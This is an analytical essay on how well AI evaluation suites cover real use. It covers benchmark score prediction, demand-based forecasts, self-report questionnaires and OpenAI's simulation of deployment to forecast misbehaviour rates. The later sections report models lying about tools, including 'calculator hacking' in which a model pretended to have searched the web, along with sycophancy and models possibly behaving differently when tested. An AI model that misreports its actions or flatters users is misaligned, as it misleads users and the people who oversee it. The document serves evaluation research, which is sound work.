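A median also hides large misses. If half the errors are below 4.6 points, the rest could be 5 points or 50. Zeng and Papailiopoulos deal with this by attaching an interval to each prediction. A small neural network, trained on cells whose true scores are known, estimates how large the error is likely to be. It uses the disagreement between several prediction methods and the amount of data available about the model and the benchmark. Call its estimate $r$. On cells outside the group under test, the method divides each actual error by its $r$ and finds the value $q$ that 90% of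 these ratios stay below. The interval is then

$$\hat s\pm q\,r.$$

If $q$ is 3 and $r$ is 4, for example, a predicted score of 60 gets an interval from 48 to 72.

The 90% intervals extend about 13.5 points either side of the prediction, roughly three times the median error. A developer who wants to know whether a model scores above 50 can therefore rely on a prediction of 75 but not on one of 58. The median error was only 1.83 points on the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated $r$, so a developer could skip those tests and run the others. The intervals contain the actual score 90% of the time on average across cells like those in the matrix, but they may miss it far more often for a model that is unlike all the others.

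### What SimBA's 95% measures

In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) use "coverage" for a quantity computed from scores alone. They report that one of the 16 datasets in HELM, a broad collection of language tests, is enough for at least 95% coverage of the whole collection. Reaching the same level takes one of 58 datasets for MMLU and 21 of 74 for BigBenchLite, a more varied collection.

The 95% is a correlation of 0.95 across models. For each dataset, Subramani and colleagues calculate the share of other models that a given model beats, then average these shares to get the model's mean win rate. They do this once for the chosen datasets and once for the full benchmark, and coverage is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of mean win rates. Coverage therefore doesn't measure the share of the content represented or the share of scores that the subset predicts correctly. Suppose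 three models score 30, 60 and 90 on the chosen dataset and 10, 11 and 12 on every other one. Their mean win rates are 0, 0.5 and 1 in both cases, so coverage is 100%, although a reader couldn't tell from the chosen scores how badly all three do elsewhere.

To choose datasets, SimBA measures how similar models' scores are on each pair of datasets. It then keeps adding the dataset that most increases the average similarity between each dataset in the benchmark and its closest match in the chosen set. This method gains little over random selection. Datasets picked at random reached 95% with an average of 2.5 on HELM and 2.3 on MMLU. On BigBenchLite, random selection needed 25.2, and seven of the nine similarity measures that Subramani and colleagues tried needed more than that. The headline figure of 21 comes from the best of the nine. Those 21 datasets are also part of the full benchmark,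 so the win rates that SimBA compares are partly calculated from the same data.

Subramani and colleagues test score prediction separately on held-out models and describe the squared errors as near zero. But squaring makes errors on a scale from 0 to 1 look smaller. An average squared error of 0.004, for instance, corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06, or six points out of 100. The held-out group for HELM also contained only six models.

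The SimBA paper also warns that a developer could run only the datasets on which its model does well and then cite SimBA to claim coverage of the whole benchmark. It advises against using a subset in place of a full evaluation when the stakes are high.

### How much simpler methods achieve

Random selection did nearly as well as SimBA's algorithm on two benchmarks, and other methods also performed similarly to BenchPress. The table compares methods on hidden scores from the BenchPress matrix.

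| Prediction method | Median error, points |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's average score | about 10 |
| The same, adjusted for the model's overall strength | about 8 |
| Regression on the most closely correlated benchmarks | 4.7 |
| BenchPress | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5, with the names of models and benchmarks hidden | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.5, with the names shown | 3.5 |

BenchPress produced a prediction for every hidden score, but the regression could do so for only 79% of them, because some benchmarks had too few models in common. GPT-5.5 received the model's known scores and results from five similar models. Showing it the names helped a lot, perhaps because it had memorized published results, which would not help with a newly released model.

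For coverage, the gap between the good methods and the first row, which uses no results from the model, matters more than which good method wins. Knowing half of a model's scores reduces the typical error on the others from about 10 points to 4.6. The benefit is smaller on a matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built from HELM, where BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for predicting each benchmark's median score.

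### Models stronger than earlier ones

Predicting scores from past models' results is most valuable for a new model that may be better than all of them. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this on a narrower problem, predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from 50 of its items. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. In one test, the methods learned from a random set of models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they learned from the weakest half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table shows the average errors of five methods in percentage points.

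| Method | Random split | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT, which models the difficulty of items | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW, a corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On similar models, regression cut the error by more than a third, and searching for a better sample barely reduced it further. On stronger models, the regression's error was almost three times that of a plain average of the 50 results. Using 200 items reduced the plain average's error to 2.0 points, but the regression's error was still 11.1.

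For example, suppose 40% of a benchmark's items are so hard that every earlier model failed them. Those items didn't distinguish any of the earlier models, so the regression gives them no weight. A new model that solves all the easy items and three quarters of the hard ones scores 90%, but the regression predicts 60%, the highest score any earlier model could have reached. The plain average avoids this error because it counts the hard items the new model solved.

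AIPW did better because it starts from the plain average. It predicts the new model's result on every item from the earlier models' results, but uses these predictions only to correct for the sample being easier or harder than the remaining items. When predicting stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, though only by 12.6% on average. Zhang and colleagues add that no method beats a plain average with twice as many items, even on similar models. This conflicts with their averages, in which the best method had an error of 2.7 with 50 items, while the plain average had an error of 3.3 with 100 random items.

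*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* also finds that new models often don't resemble earlier ones closely enough for a small fixed subset of items to work, and proposes choosing items separately for each model. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) tries to make better use of old evaluations by comparing models' stored answers, even when the models answered different questions.

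The BenchPress study offers some evidence that predictability carries over to new models. BenchPress predicted the scores of 27 new models from older ones, and with five known scores the errors stayed moderate, from 2.9 points for GPT-5 nano to 7.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, new models often have close relatives among those released a few months earlier, and the new models in this test did not have to be stronger than the older ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that predictions got worse when BenchPress learned only from the oldest third of their models. To predict a stronger model with no comparable model in the matrix, they recommend a different method, based on how capabilities grow with scale. Reports of a suite's predictability should therefore include the date and the models tested, since a suite that predicts other scores well this year may not do so for the next generation.

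### Inferable scores and unnecessary benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that they identify "benchmark scores that are currently inferable from others, not benchmarks whose existence is unnecessary". A predicted score of 70 doesn't show which 30% of items the model fails. It also doesn't show whether the model has seen the test questions, which an evaluator might suspect if the real score were 90. BenchPress can predict scores on a benchmark only because people have run that benchmark on other models. If everyone stopped running the benchmarks that are easy to predict, nobody would notice when their scores stopped being predictable.

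These tests also hide only published scores. Developers choose what to report and may leave out a benchmark on which their model does unexpectedly badly. Such results would probably be the hardest to predict, but they are among the 77% of cells that are empty, so they don't affect the measured error.

A larger limitation is that the matrix contains only benchmarks. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 argues that a model that scores 90% on a benchmark rarely succeeds on 90% of the tasks the benchmark is named after, partly because designers pick tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check automatically. If all 133 benchmarks share that bias, scores on five of them could perfectly predict the other 128 and still be weak evidence of how well a model handles vague requests or work that takes a human a week to judge.

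An evaluator could in principle add success in real use to the matrix as a column. The shop might try five assistants on real messages, record how often each succeeds, and predict the rate for a sixth from its public scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a similar test on 23 well-filled benchmarks, revealing only a few models' scores on each. With five scores revealed, the 80% intervals were about 32 points wide, and with 20 they were still 23 points wide. The shop would learn whether the sixth assistant is likely to be good or terrible, but not whether it fails on 2% of messages or 10%. Without any results from real use, it could not estimate the new column's weights.

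## Predicting behaviour in a new situation from its features

A forecast of a model's average score leaves open which cases the model will get wrong. Under another definition, a suite covers a new situation if an evaluator who has the suite's results and a description of the situation can forecast what the model will do there. The description consists of features, such as how much arithmetic a message requires or whether the customer is in a hurry. The evaluator uses the suite to fit a function $g$ that turns the features $x(s)$ of a situation $s$ into a forecast,

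$$\hat R(s)=g\big(x(s)\big),$$

of the model's chance $R(s)$ of succeeding, or of doing whatever else is of interest. Coverage then depends on how good these forecasts are in situations that played no part in fitting $g$.

### The person-situation debate

Psychologists spent decades on the same question about people. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel argued that people's behaviour in one situation correlates only weakly with their behaviour in another. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) cites the book among its sources for the estimate that a personality trait rarely correlates with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. At a correlation of 0.20, a trait score explains 4% of the variation in the behaviour. Psychologists known as situationists concluded that traits matter much less for predicting behaviour than people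 assume.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor sample of a person's behaviour. According to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019), he showed for several kinds of behaviour that reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions, much as a ranking of models becomes more reliable with more items. But averages mostly predict other averages. A colleague's average punctuality this month may predict her average next month very well without showing whether she will be late tomorrow. It also matters whether the occasions are alike, because someone who is always late for meetings and always early for trains is stable over time but inconsistent across situations.

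Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, built a theory around patterns of this kind. They proposed that people differ in which expectations, feelings and goals come to mind easily, and in how these interact with each other and with the situation. Each person therefore has a fairly stable set of "if-then" patterns, such as doing X if A happens and Y if B happens. Bay Path University's textbook chapter *Rotter and Mischel* explains that the theory accounts both for what a person is like in general and for how that person varies between situations.

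Suppose researchers observe two children who are teased by other children on half the occasions and told off by an adult on the other half. Each child is aggressive on 30% of all occasions. The first is aggressive on 60% of the occasions when he is teased and never when he is told off, and the second has the reverse pattern. A forecast of 30% is wrong for both children in both situations, but someone who knows each child's pattern can forecast all four rates exactly. Mischel, Shoda and Mendoza-Denton (2002), in *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality*, point out that psychologists had customarily treated situations as noise and averaged over them, which here would hide the difference between the children.

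So behaviour can differ a great deal between situations and still be predictable. In the terms of generalizability theory, the if-then pattern is part of the interaction, which counts as error when the aim is to rank people or models. If features of the items explain some of it, then

$$(MI)_{ji}=\sum_f \beta_{jf}\,z_{if}+\varepsilon_{ji},$$

where $z_{if}$ is how strongly feature $f$ is present in item $i$, $\beta_{jf}$ is how much that feature matters to model $j$ in particular, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is the remainder. An evaluator who ignores the features has to average the whole interaction away, whereas one who knows them can forecast the first part. The $\beta$s have to come from tests of the model in question, because the same feature can push two models in opposite directions, as the map-reduce scaffold did in Gringras's study.

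Even when one person's behaviour varies a lot, the variation may not be predictable. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, used a language model to estimate psychological profiles from three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users. Between 72 and 74% of the variation, including measurement error, was between posts by the same user, and they attribute it largely to context. When they subtracted each forum's average from its posts, the share due to stable differences between users barely changed, from 0.273 to 0.266. If forums shifted everyone's profile in a consistent way, removing that shift should have raised the share noticeably. Knowing which forum someone was posting in would therefore apparently not have helped much in predicting their profile.

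### A rule and a deadline

Suppose a model never breaks a company's rules when it has no deadline, but breaks one in 40% of cases when it does. Deadlines occur in 25% of use, so the overall rate is

$$0.75\times0+0.25\times0.4=10\%.$$

A suite of 200 items without deadlines will produce no violations. If the items were drawn at random from actual use, we could be 95% confident that the violation rate is below 1.5%. But that estimate is sound only for work without deadlines, and it is very inaccurate for the work the model will actually do.

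Now suppose that 100 of the 200 items have a deadline. About 40 of them will end in a violation, and none of the others will. The plain average of 20% is too high, because deadlines are more common in the suite than in real use. They occur in 25% of real use, so the weighted rate is 10%. The same weighting reduces the margin of error from about ten percentage points on the 40% rate to about 2.5 points on the overall rate. For a customer with deadlines in 60% of its work, the same results give a forecast of 24% without further testing.

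A random sample of 200 cases from use would contain about 50 cases with deadlines and 20 violations. It would give a violation rate of about 10% even if nobody had thought about deadlines, which is good enough for a claim about the average in unchanged use. But as a forecast for single situations, 10% is too high for about three quarters of them and far too low for the rest.

There are two common measures of how good such forecasts are. One is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins and compares the average forecast $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the rate $\bar y_b$ then observed:

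$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert\bar p_b-\bar y_b\rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. The other measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the behaviour occurred had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Forecasting a 10% chance of a violation in every case gives an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Forecasting 0% without a deadline and 40% with one also gives an ECE of 0, but raises the AUROC to about 0.92. The AUROC stays below 1 because the model obeys the rules in 60% of the cases with deadlines. The share of correct yes-or-no forecasts is 90% for both forecasting methods, because "no violation" is the better guess with or without a deadline.

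### Rating what each item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to forecast individual results from features. It starts from the complaint that DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition doesn't distinguish its chances on an easy problem from its chances on a hard one.

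One set of features consists of 18 demands that a test item can make. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, attention or working out what other people believe. Five are areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which is how much work the item requires, and atypicality, which is how much the item differs from common material. Atypicality matters because a model may have memorized a familiar question. A written rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 and above for each demand, with three example items per level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for working out what other people believe and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

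A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the items. For each demand, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of the demand and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. To stop other demands from distorting the curve, they included an item at level 3 only if none of its other demands was above 3. The 18 abilities make up the model's profile.

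A model's ability profile supports rough forecasts. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the item requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. For better forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each model, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It takes an item's 18 demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and returns a probability of success.

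They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text. One was a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict whether the tested model would succeed. The other was a random forest given the average of the numerical codes for the question's words. The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar benchmarks: AUROC, ECE | New tasks: AUROC, ECE | New benchmarks: AUROC, ECE |
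|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84, 0.04 | 0.79, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.12 |
| Word codes | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.48, 0.11 |

On familiar benchmarks, the ratings discriminated no better than the fine-tuned model, but they were better calibrated. Training also took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor, not counting the work of rating the items. On new benchmarks, the ratings were better at both discrimination and calibration. The word codes did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.39 for LLaMA-3.1-405B. They presumably relied on associations between words and benchmark difficulty in the training data that didn't hold for the new benchmarks.

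The results differed between kinds of model, which the averages don't show. On new benchmarks, the AUROC of the demand-based predictor was still 0.83 for GPT-4o, but it fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, which reasons step by step before answering. The fine-tuned model reached 0.70 for o1, the strongest model in the study, so rating the demands improved discrimination very little. It improved calibration much more, with an ECE of 0.015 compared with 0.095 for the fine-tuned model.

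Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. One is that the battery has very few items hard enough to challenge the best models, which still succeeded fairly often at level 5. This problem has presumably grown, because models have improved greatly since o1. The other is that the 20 benchmarks leave large parts of the space of demands empty. They hypothesize that if the training items covered that space efficiently, forecasts for any new benchmark would be as good as those for familiar ones.

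If that hypothesis holds, an evaluator could check coverage before running a model by looking for combinations of demands with no items nearby. The hypothesis is untested, and no suite could include every combination, since six levels for each of 18 demands give about $10^{14}$. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the demands predict about as well as all 18, but even six have 46,656 combinations, nearly three times the number of items in the battery. Predicting performance in the gaps from nearby items therefore requires assuming that demands combine in a regular way.

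The paper later appeared in *Nature*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, gives an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-405B, and describes the method as working even on unfamiliar tasks. In the preprint, predictions for those two models had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar benchmarks, and 0.83 and 0.82 on new ones. The 88% may also be an AUROC, in which case it doesn't mean that 88% of predictions were correct.

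All of this concerns capabilities. The Effective Altruism Forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by a secondary author of the paper, describes propensities as a future extension that could be useful for alignment. This extension is harder than adding a few rubrics. For capabilities, greater demands generally make success less likely, so the direction of the effect is known before testing. In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' formula for propensities, however, a system can have too little or too much of a tendency, and the limits differ from item to item, so someone would have to rate both limits for every new situation.

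### Predicting from the most similar question

Evaluators can also skip the ratings and assume that a model will respond to a new question as it did to the most similar old ones. In a small early test, Thee Ho tried this on yes-or-no questions about whether a model would say a given statement, such as "It's important to be kind to others". The questions cover traits such as agreeableness, political views and willingness to take risks.

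An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, and the angle between two lists gives a similarity score, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For a new question $s$, the forecast is the average of the model's stored responses $y_i$ to the $K$ most similar questions, weighted by similarity:

$$\hat y(s)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{sim}(s,s_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{sim}(s,s_i)}.$$

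Ho used the log-probability of the model's answer as $y_i$. The forecasts correlated highly with the actual responses across many models, and averaging three or five neighbours did slightly better than using one.

This isn't very surprising, because the nearest neighbour typically has a similarity of about 0.9. One statement in the data is that risk makes life exciting and one should live on the edge, and another is that taking risks makes life fun and interesting. Predicting one from the other is closer to predicting a paraphrase than a new situation. Ho repeated the test without the closest matches. Excluding neighbours above 0.9 lowered the correlation by only about 0.02 where it had been above 0.85, and by about 0.10 where it had been below 0.7. Excluding those above 0.8 lowered it by about 0.20. For all but one model, the predictions were still better than those made from other models'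 answers to the same question.

Ho then put the words "Hitler mode:" in front of every question. For most models, stored answers to the ordinary questions now predicted the new answers poorly, and for some traits the correlations were negative. Agreeableness was among the traits that changed most. Answers about whether the model wanted its goals to stay the same changed little and remained mostly predictable. The forecasts became accurate again when Ho instead used stored answers to other questions with the same prefix and measured similarity with the model's own internal activations. Answers to similar questions were still related, but only within the new context.

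The prefix lowered similarity to the nearest ordinary question from about 0.9 to 0.7, and Ho suggests trusting forecasts less when the nearest neighbour is far away. That is a sensible precaution against strange prompts, but I expect it wouldn't detect the deadline. Adding "I need this by five o'clock" to a long message barely changes its overall meaning, so the nearest neighbours would be the same message without a deadline, and the method would forecast zero with high confidence.

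### Asking the model

An easier approach is to ask the model how it tends to behave. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this with 11 models on four tasks, comparing two kinds of questionnaire. The Big Five, a standard personality inventory, asks about general traits, such as whether the respondent is cautious. The other, based on the theory of planned behaviour, asks about one act in one context, such as whether the respondent intends to flip cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, such stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

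The researchers ran each model in 54 set-ups, which differed in features such as the system prompt and the randomness of the output, and computed the correlation between self-report and behaviour across those set-ups. This correlation shows whether a model behaves more honestly in the set-ups where it reports being more honest, but not whether a model that claims to be honest is more honest than other models.

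The table gives the results for the specific questionnaires. In the "same conversation" column, the model could still see its answers to the questionnaire while doing the task. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour matched between the two conditions.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two conditions |
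|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to others' opinions (sycophancy) | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The Big Five predicted essentially nothing. On honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking, its best correlation was 0.07 even within one conversation.

Sycophancy is the most informative failure. The models gave fairly similar self-reports in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour changed completely. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it, so the questionnaire influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Having just answered a questionnaire is a feature of the situation that customers' conversations lack. The researchers recommend eliciting self-reports and behaviour in separate sessions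 if the aim is to predict behaviour in deployment.

Implicit bias also shows that a model's self-report can predict its behaviour without being consistent with it. Set-ups in which a model reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped answers, whether or not the questionnaire was in view. Taken at face value, the self-report is misleading, but a forecaster who knows about the reversal can use a correlation of −0.66 as well as one of 0.66.

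Even the strongest positive correlation, 0.53, explains only about 28% of the variation. Pooled over the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation once the conversations were separate. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the link to behaviour, and for honesty it lowered the correlation from 0.53 to 0.38. Self-reports that predicted behaviour on one task did not always predict it on another, so an evaluator would have to validate the questionnaire separately for each behaviour, which would remove much of what the questionnaire would save.

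### Features nobody thought to vary

The main difficulty with this definition is knowing the relevant features in advance. If no item in a suite has a deadline, $z_{if}$ is zero for every item, and no analysis of the results can recover $\beta_{jf}$. Holding out some items to check the forecasts doesn't help, because those items have no deadlines either, so the forecasts will look excellent until the model goes into use. Being a test is an especially awkward feature because every item in a suite has it, so test items alone can't show whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

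Even a sensible designer would leave out some relevant features. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, mildly emotional stories before moral choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The stories described things like a foul smell or a pleasant picnic and had no bearing on the choices. The researchers took the idea from experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of the right action by more than 30% on average, even in clear-cut cases.

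Much of that drop came from adding any story at all, since neutral and pleasant ones also lowered LLaMA's probability of acting well. Across the models, the largest gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was just over 10%. An evaluator who had guessed that mood was the relevant feature would have missed the larger effect of adding irrelevant text. Three of the four models were small, with three or four billion parameters, and several effects on GPT-4.1 were not statistically significant, so larger models may be less affected by such text. But it would be hard to guess beforehand which irrelevant details still affect them.

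Evaluators who are unsure which features matter can vary many at once. Suppose they list 20 candidates and include each in a random half of the 200 items. They can then compare 100 items that have a given feature with 100 that don't, without making the suite 20 times larger. If 40 of the 100 items with a deadline led to violations and none of the other 100 did, the effect would be obvious. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 features with no effect would also appear to have one, so any feature flagged this way needs a second test. Effects that depend on a combination of features are much harder to detect. If the model breaks rules only when a deadline coincides with four other features, only about six of the 200 items will have all five, and at the same 40% rate only two or three will end in a violation.

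The list of candidate features can come from real use. A random sample of cases will include violations that happen under deadlines even if nobody had thought of deadlines, and someone can then read those cases and look for what they have in common. This only works for behaviour that is common enough to appear in the sample and recognizable to the reader.

Features may also come from inside the model. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, searched an eight-billion-parameter model for internal features that respond to personality-related text. The one they chose for conscientiousness was active in 347 of 500 descriptions of conscientious behaviour and 31 of 500 descriptions of the opposite, and the gap persisted when they reworded the descriptions. Strengthening or weakening such features shifted the model's choices in a separate set of situations. The study didn't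 test forecasts, but internal features may be useful for forecasting because they could reflect the situation as the model perceives it, which is the aspect of situations Mischel stressed. For example, a Friday deadline may put no pressure on a model that expects to finish in a minute, but a rubric that only records whether the message contains a date would still count it as a deadline.

Until evaluators have a better way to find the relevant features, a claim of coverage in this sense should list the features that the suite varied and the range of each. A customer can compare a claim such as "We tested rule-following with and without deadlines, in English, in conversations of up to 20 messages" with its own work. If the customer's conversations run to 200 messages, it at least knows that the forecast is an extrapolation.

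## Predicting how often a behaviour occurs in use

A suite can be defined as covering the target situations if its results accurately forecast how often each behaviour will occur there. An evaluator who doesn't know which features of a situation matter can draw cases at random from real use and count how often the model misbehaves. But an unreleased model has no real use to sample.

### How deployment simulation works

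OpenAI avoids this problem by reusing conversations that people had with an earlier model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the method in five steps.

Suppose GPT-5.4 is about to replace GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT. The researchers first pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and delete the rest. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any important ones. They then settle on a grader for each behaviour, which is a prompt with instructions for another model on what to look for. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast of how often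 that behaviour will occur in use. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

The simulation covers only one reply, because the user's real next message responded to the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

The forecast here is $r(5.4\to5.2)$, the rate of a behaviour when model 5.4 replies to prefixes from model 5.2's conversations. The target is $r(5.4)$, the rate in model 5.4's own real conversations.

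### Sample size and auditing

Williams and colleagues claim that their method largely turns coverage into a problem of sample size and auditing. A situation that makes up 1% of use will make up about 1% of a large random sample, even if no one has thought of it, so nobody has to list or weight kinds of situation. A failure can then go undetected only if the sample is too small to contain it or the audit misses it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that sample size depends on computing power, whereas expanding a traditional suite depends on people writing more tests.

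The claim holds only for the traffic that the prefixes come from. The study used ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models. The shop's assistant would probably run through the API, so a larger sample of ChatGPT conversations wouldn't represent it any better. Checking the forecasts after release doesn't reveal this gap, because the researchers measure the real rates on the same filtered traffic.

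There is less evidence about the audit. The only new misalignment that the researchers know of in this traffic was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The audit would have found this before release if it had been run on simulated conversations. But it was fairly common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would catch something rare or subtle. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) looks for unknown failures by examining how users respond to the model, and those responses are missing when the simulation stops at the model's reply.

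### Three tests after release

Once the model is in use, Williams and colleagues check whether their list of behaviours left out anything important (taxonomy coverage), whether each behaviour's rate moved in the predicted direction, and whether the predicted rates were close to the real ones (calibration).

For GPT-5.4, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. To estimate how common a missed type could be, the researchers assume that the audit always notices a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new types. Being 95% sure of missing none of them then requires each type to have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which means about 20 expected appearances. Twenty in 700,000 is roughly 0.003%, so if the assumptions are right, the audit had at least a 95% chance of finding every new type more common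 than that.

The other two tests used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they covered 20 categories: 11 of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine of misalignment, such as lying about tools. One rival forecast is that each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. Another is based on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. This second forecast is available for only nine of the 11 disallowed-content categories.

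The rate for each of these nine categories rose or fell with each of three model changes, giving 27 cases. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the direction.

| Size of the real change | Cases | Simulation | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation predicted better than the hard prompts only for the larger changes. The hard prompts missed six of these, three of them on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts and so the comparison predicted no direction. Failing to predict a direction is a real weakness in a test, but a different one from predicting the wrong one. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the hard prompts in seven. Across all tracked categories, including those with no hard prompts, the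 simulation was right for 84% of the larger changes.

### High correlation, uneven calibration

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of the forecasts were far off, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
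| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. Calculator hacking also tripled, but the simulation predicted a large fall, so the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

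On the published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the simulation's forecasts have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates. This correlation is high mainly because some behaviours are much more common than others, with real rates ranging from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000. GPT-5.2's old rates, used unchanged as forecasts, correlate almost as well, at about 0.87. The 21-fold error on calculator hacking lowers the simulation's correlation only from 0.95 to 0.88.

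Calibration requires the forecast rates to be accurate. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so the forecast for a real rate of 10 might be 15 or 6.7. The median is also about 1.5 for GPT-5.4 alone and for the unchanged GPT-5.2 rates. The simulation also tended to underestimate, which a correlation doesn't measure. Its forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviours and too high for seven, and the typical forecast was about a third below the real rate.

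The researchers had chosen a measure of accuracy in advance. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the loss is

$$L(p)=-\frac{K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N},$$

which is smallest when $p$ equals the observed rate $K/N$. The simulation had a lower loss than the "no change" forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The test gave $p=0.66$, which is no support for the claim that the simulation is more accurate. Common behaviours dominate this measure, so a few of them decided the result. The gain on lying about tools was about the size of the loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking tipped the balance.

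The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while predicting "no change" was better in six of the other nine. OpenAI argues, correctly, that the categories with large changes are the most important to get right. But choosing them after the fact favours the simulation, because "no change" is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each one. Before release, a developer doesn't know which categories will change that much.

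The simulation had a lower loss than the rates estimated from hard prompts in six of nine categories ($p=0.047$). Those estimates came from lines fitted to only three earlier models, so they were not very hard to beat. Williams and colleagues also corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered, but the forecasts in the table were not wholly made before release. The team registered one set on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

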